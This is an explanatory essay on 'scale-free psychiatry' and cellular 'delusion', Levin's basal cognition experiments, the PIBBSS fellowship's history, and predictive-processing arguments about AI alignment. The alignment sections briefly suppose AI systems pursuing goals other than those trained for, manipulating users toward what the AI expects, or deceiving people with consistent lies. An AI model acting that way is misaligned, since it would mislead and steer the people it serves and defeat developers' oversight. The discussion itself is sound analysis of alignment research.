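A patient who feels no emotion about anything may become convinced of being dead. If inference requires conscious deliberation, and the conviction struck the patient suddenly one morning, then the belief rests on no inference and strictly isn't a delusion. Psychiatrists would reject that conclusion. If unconscious steps count as inference, the belief can qualify as a delusion, but it is still unclear whether the inference was incorrect. According to Bongiorno (2021), the psychologist Brendan Maher was the first to suggest that delusions arise by inference. Maher denied that the inference was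 faulty. On this view, the patient has explained a very strange experience in a normal way.

Some of the disagreement is about facts. According to the rival two-factor theory, people with delusions also have an impaired ability to evaluate what they are inclined to believe. Researchers can look for such an impairment, and whether it exists doesn't depend on how they define inference.

The chapter's solution is a minimal definition of inference that does not require conscious deliberation, propositional content, or standards concerned only with truth and evidence. Laukaityte and Colombo maintain that this definition still fits clear cases of delusion in patients.

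Dropping purely epistemic standards creates a problem here. A lonely person may be happier believing that a famous stranger loves them. If usefulness counts towards a good inference, the inference behind this belief might be fairly good, yet the belief is a textbook delusion. Laukaityte and Colombo could answer that such beliefs usually serve people badly in the end, for instance when the stranger calls the police. That is often true, but the diagnosis would then depend on the belief's consequences, while the manual's definition was about how the person came to the belief.

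### Can cells have disorders of the mind?

Because the minimal definition doesn't mention brains, Laukaityte and Colombo can propose using it to explore delusion in many kinds of system, including very simple organisms, soft robots and collective agents. When Laukaityte announced the chapter in November 2024, she called it provocative and used the phrase "scale-free psychiatry". She reasoned that if "cognition all the way down" is right about perception, learning and memory when they work, it should also apply when they go wrong.

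"Cognition all the way down" is a slogan of the biologist Michael Levin and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who regard living things as made of parts that themselves have some cognition. It belongs to the field of basal cognition, which studies organisms with a simple nervous system or none. One of Levin's experiments shows the appeal of this view. Flatworms learned to find liver in rough-bottomed dishes, and Levin then cut off their heads. According to Scientific American, the worms that regrew from the tails went for the food sooner than worms from smooth dishes. Their brains were new, so some trace of the training must have survived outside the head.

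Chis Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, want to identify cognition by how efficiently a living system searches for solutions, which researchers can measure in cells as well as animals. If cells have even a modest capacity to search this way, they can presumably also do it badly.

The best worked-out case for disorders of inference in cells comes from Levin's group, not Laukaityte. In *Active inference, morphogenesis, and computational psychiatry*, Pio-Lopez, Kuchling and colleagues (2022) simulated eight identical cells that had to arrange themselves into a simple worm with a head, a body and a tail. Each cell had the same model of which chemical signals it should sense at each position, and it moved, specialised and sent signals to reduce its prediction errors. With ordinary settings, the worm formed correctly.

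The researchers then changed the precisions, much as psychiatrists do in models of schizophrenia and autism. When the cells gave incoming signals far too much weight, they all became gut cells and clustered in a rough circle, which the researchers compare to a tumour. When the cells started with a very strong prior that they were gut cells, they behaved like gut cells for 28 simulation steps and then only partly recovered. When the cells gave incoming signals too little weight, several never fully specialised. In another run, two cells with excessive precision disrupted the worm, and reducing their signalling and their sensitivity to other cells repaired it.

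Pio-Lopez and colleagues also experimented on living frog embryos. They reasoned that thioridazine, a schizophrenia drug that blocks dopamine receptors, might lower sensory precision in cells and so disturb development. They treated six batches of 100 embryos and compared them with an equal number of untreated ones. Abnormal faces appeared in 81 treated embryos and no untreated ones, and swelling from excess fluid appeared in 76 treated embryos and 9 untreated ones.

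These results are weaker than they appear from the totals, because a single batch supplied 55 of the 81 abnormal faces and 46 of the 76 cases of swelling. The model was also too coarse to predict which defects would occur. Many drugs harm embryos, and thioridazine acts on more than dopamine receptors. The experiment is good evidence that the drug disturbs development, but it doesn't show that the drug does so by making cells infer badly.

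Pio-Lopez and colleagues claim that one mathematical description covers some errors in both psychiatric conditions and birth defects, which is much easier to defend than the claim that a cell could be deluded. They don't match particular conditions to particular defects, and they note that culture and society shape mental illness in ways their cells cannot capture.

Calling a cell deluded stretches the word a long way. A person with a delusion typically keeps a belief even after hearing other people deny it. A cell that ignores its neighbours' signals is a little like this, and is probably the closest parallel available. But psychiatrists treat delusions largely because of what they do to a person's life, and a cell has no reputation to lose and isn't frightened by what it believes, if it believes anything.

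Rorot (2026), in *Looking for keys in model organisms*, identifies a further problem with learning about people from cells. Researchers in basal cognition often start from what they know about brains and look for something similar in a simpler organism. Using that similarity as evidence about brains would then be circular. Rorot writes about neuroscience in general, but the warning applies directly to Laukaityte, who asked in her post what we could learn about our own minds from scale-free psychiatry. If a biologist calls a cell deluded because it resembles a deluded patient, we learn nothing new about the patient from the cell.

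Independent experiments can break the circle, and Rorot thinks flatworm research is better placed to provide them than "plant neurobiology", which critics attacked for likening, on thin evidence, the transport of a plant hormone to signalling between neurons. Levin's group used a drug to temporarily block the channels through which flatworm cells exchange electrical signals. Many of the worms grew a second head, and the altered body plan persisted when they regrew later without more of the drug, a result that holds whatever the process is called.

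Psychiatric language would be worth using if it led biologists to a treatment they would otherwise have missed. Repairing the two faulty cells could lead to such a treatment, but in 2022 Pio-Lopez and colleagues had repaired them only in simulation.

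## The PIBBSS fellowship and AI alignment

To learn about human minds from cells, researchers have to show that the two are alike in relevant ways. PIBBSS took on a similar problem with machines. Its founders thought that what researchers know about brains, evolution, markets and other natural forms of intelligence could help align AI.

### The founding bet

Alignment researchers worry mainly about AI systems more powerful than today's, which they can only study indirectly. They can experiment on current models and hope the lessons carry over. They can also work out mathematically how an ideally rational agent would behave, though it is hard to check the results against anything real. PIBBSS backed a third approach, studying the intelligence that already exists in nature and society and asking what AI will have in common with it.

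In a retrospective on its first fellowship, PIBBSS calls this a "bet" and argues that it could ground thinking about advanced AI more firmly in evidence. The organisers also expected others to neglect such work because the fields are so far apart. They were sceptical of "interdisciplinary for the sake of it" and wanted each project to have a specific reason for expecting a connection.

They also warned that natural and artificial systems may differ in important ways. Evolution is a good example. Natural selection favoured humans who left many descendants, but humans later invented contraception. Similarly, an AI trained to score well on some measure might end up pursuing something else. But natural selection acts only through organisms' survival and reproduction, while a training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a network directly, and developers can stop, inspect and retrain the result.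 We need to work out which of these differences matter before we can learn much about AI from the human case.

### The first fellowship, summer 2022

PIBBSS's call for applications, *What can we learn from biological and social systems*, invited researchers from evolutionary biology, neuroscience, linguistics, legal theory, media studies and several other fields. The Long-Term Future Fund gave the programme a grant. The organisers partnered with two existential risk initiatives, one Swiss and one at Stanford, and a research centre at Charles University in Prague.

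Of the 121 applicants, about 60 reached a work task, about 40 reached an interview, and 20 became fellows. About five of the fellows came from philosophy, four from neuroscience and computational cognitive science, and four from physics and complex systems. The rest were mostly biologists and economists. Only four had encountered technical work on AI risk before, and six knew almost nothing about the subject.

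The organisers therefore began with a six-week reading group on AI risk. The fellowship itself lasted 12 weeks, from mid-June to early September. Fellows worked on research projects under 14 mentors from AI alignment, received $3,000 a month, and could use a shared office in Prague.

The fellowship also included two retreats. The first, outside Oxford, covered basic ideas such as instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to seek the same means, like money or computing power. At the second, near Prague, fellows presented their research and practised "double crux", in which two people who disagree look for a claim that would change both their minds. One practice topic was whether representations play a fundamentally different role in human and cellular cognition, a question close to the one Laukaityte and Colombo later wrote about. Michael Levin, the biologist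 behind "cognition all the way down", gave a talk in the fellowship's speaker series.

### How well it worked

PIBBSS judged that at least 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress on promising research. Its examples include work on how brains shape their own rewards and on goal-directed behaviour as a dynamical system, which changes over time according to fixed rules. The organisers also believed that 11 to 15 fellows had gained significant exposure to AI risk. Eight of the ten mentors who answered a survey said the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done.

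These are the judgements of the organisers, who were applying for money to run the programme again. But they openly acknowledged its main failure, that fellows had published too little. They blamed this partly on academic incentives, because fellows with university careers tended to aim for papers, which take longer than forum posts.

One reader asked why the retrospective didn't link to the projects it praised. The organisers replied that some manuscripts had been submitted to academic venues and that other projects were still going. Some teams had not published because of concerns about hazardous information, and some projects were meant only to inform the mentor's own research. These are fair reasons not to publish, but they left outsiders with little way to check how much progress there had been.

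The results by subject are more useful for judging the bet itself. Just over half the projects dealt with the foundations of intelligent systems, such as what makes something an agent or how goals arise in complex systems. About half of these gained momentum. Philosophers and cognitive scientists already ask such questions in much the same vocabulary, so they could start quickly. But, as the organisers acknowledge, this work helps AI safety mostly indirectly.

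Five other projects were about the foundations of "prosaic" alignment, which deals with systems built by today's machine learning methods. These projects could have been more directly useful, but their results were more mixed, and mentors were less excited about them afterwards. The ones that went well were mostly by fellows who already knew some machine learning. Outside knowledge seems to have transferred most easily where its benefits were least direct. This counts somewhat against the bet, although five projects are too few to be conclusive.

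### The programme up to 2026

The fellowship has run every summer since. After the second round, in 2023, PIBBSS described the fellowship as "centrally a talent intervention", meaning it was mainly intended to develop people for the field. PIBBSS said the 2024 fellows were more senior and produced more finished work. One mentor described a result in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a neural network compute, as "a 70th percentile paper". This work was closer to ordinary AI research than much of the 2022 work, and the organisers said they wanted a better balance of research directions in future.

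A former fellowship lead who posts as clem_acs has defended the programme's more speculative side. They argue that basic research on agency and minds benefits greatly from contact with experiments and is likely to inform work on near-future systems. They also agreed with a critic that PIBBSS should publish how it selects applicants and sets research priorities, and conceded that it did not do this very well.

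The organisation is now called Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but the fellowship keeps the old name. For summer 2026 PrincInt offered fellows in London $4,000 a month plus help with housing. It also advertised two-year postdoctoral posts in Toronto on the mathematics of interpretability, a subject far removed from ecology and legal theory. PIBBSS counted more than 73 alumni in 2026, some of them at AI companies and in government, and announced its first winter fellowship, in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. A separate South African fellowship on cooperative AI had already borrowed its methods, as the Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledges in *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*.

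### The evidence for Laukaityte's part

There is very little public evidence of what Laukaityte did at PIBBSS. Her Akademie Solitude biography mentions her fellowships with the Forethought Foundation and the Diverse Intelligences Summer Institute but not PIBBSS. It introduces those two with "most notably", so there may well have been others. But PIBBSS is also missing from Aarhus University's notice, her short biographies in the *Public Domain Review* and *Aeon*, and the description on her Bluesky page.

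None of these profiles gives a year, mentor, project or output, so they do not confirm that she was an early fellow. The list of fellows on PIBBSS's website, which the organisers mention in their retrospective, is the obvious place to check.

Laukaityte's background would have suited the 2022 round, in which nearly half the fellows were philosophers or brain scientists. The dates would also have worked, since her stay at Solitude began in October, about a month after the fellowship ended. She could have taken part that summer, but this is hardly evidence that she did.

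PIBBSS did not name the fellow who investigated, in 2022, how well people could resist being "corrupted or mind-hacked" by future AI systems. Laukaityte works on a related subject, how suggestion changes what people feel, but several others in the group also knew a good deal about minds, so there is no good reason to credit her with the project.

Laukaityte's published remarks closest to AI alignment are in her work with Colombo and concern whether artificial systems can make inferences. This is a separate question from whether such systems would pursue the aims people give them.

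### What others have argued from predictive processing

PIBBSS listed predictive processing as a possible theme for later workshops, and several writers have applied the theory to alignment. The arguments that follow are theirs, not Laukaityte's.

The most optimistic came from the philosopher William Ratoff in *Can the predictive processing model of the mind ameliorate the value-alignment problem?* (2021). Ratoff argues that future AI with general intelligence will probably work by predictive processing, because engineers might choose that design, find it the easiest to build, or discover that nothing else works. Ratoff also argues that any AI of this kind would come to share people's moral motivations, whatever its initial goals. If so, even an AI built by someone with no interest in safety would pose little threat.

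The second step seems less strange under active inference, in which an intention to act is something like a prediction that one will act. An AI that learned about behaviour from mostly decent people might come to predict decent behaviour from itself, and then carry it out. But a system can predict people accurately without copying them, as con artists do. Cruel people's brains also work by predictive processing, if the theory is right about human brains.

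Companies later built their leading AI systems as language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text, rather than with the full architecture Ratoff had in mind. These models learned a lot about human morality from that text, and also about fraud and cruelty. Developers had to train them further to make them reasonably helpful and safe. This suggests that learning to predict people is not enough to produce good values, though it is an imperfect test of Ratoff's argument, because a model trained only on text does not act on the world and sense the results.

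Jan Kulveit, one of the people PIBBSS thanked for helping with its first fellowship, examined that difference with Clem von Stengel and Roman Leventov in *Predictive Minds: LLMs As Atypical Active Inference Agents* (2023). Their main claim is that language models already fit the active inference framework in most respects but lack a tight loop between acting and perceiving the effects. In 2023, for example, a chatbot that recommended a recipe usually got no feedback on how the meal turned out. They expected this loop to close soon. Models might then become more self-aware and might start reducing their prediction errors by changing the world.

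People sometimes do something similar. Someone who expects the other guests at a party to dislike them may act so coldly that the guests do. The person has made their own prediction come true and learns nothing from it. An AI that acted this way could push users towards whatever it already expected of them.

The loop has since closed considerably. Developers now run language models as agents that write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. They also train models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to a reward. The forecast about feedback was therefore right, but the prediction about motives is harder to assess. An agent may fix a program simply because training rewarded working programs, without any drive to make the world more predictable.

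Active inference can treat a reward as one more thing the system expects to receive, as a defender could point out. But the theory can then describe almost any system that pursues a goal, and its critics in psychiatry worry about this same flexibility.

In December 2025 the neuroscientist Rajesh Rao and colleagues made a more practical proposal in *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*. They point out that language models rely on prediction, as the brain does in predictive theories, but leave out three other parts of those theories: actions closely tied to the model of the world, complex knowledge built from simpler reusable parts, and episodic memory, which stores particular events. They argue that adding these components would make AI safer, easier to understand, and more like a human mind.

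They argue mainly that present faults stem from the missing parts. For example, a model may make things up partly because it learned words without learning what happens when one acts on them. Connecting its knowledge to action could help it better understand what is true and what its own actions cause.

This might well make an AI more competent, but safety requires more than competence. Humans have all of these components and still deceive and harm one another. An AI with bad aims could pursue them more effectively if it understood consequences better, and remembering past events would help it keep its lies consistent. The proposal is more promising as a way to make AI easier to understand, since engineers can often inspect a system more easily if it has separate parts with known functions. They would still have to check that the parts performed only those functions after training.
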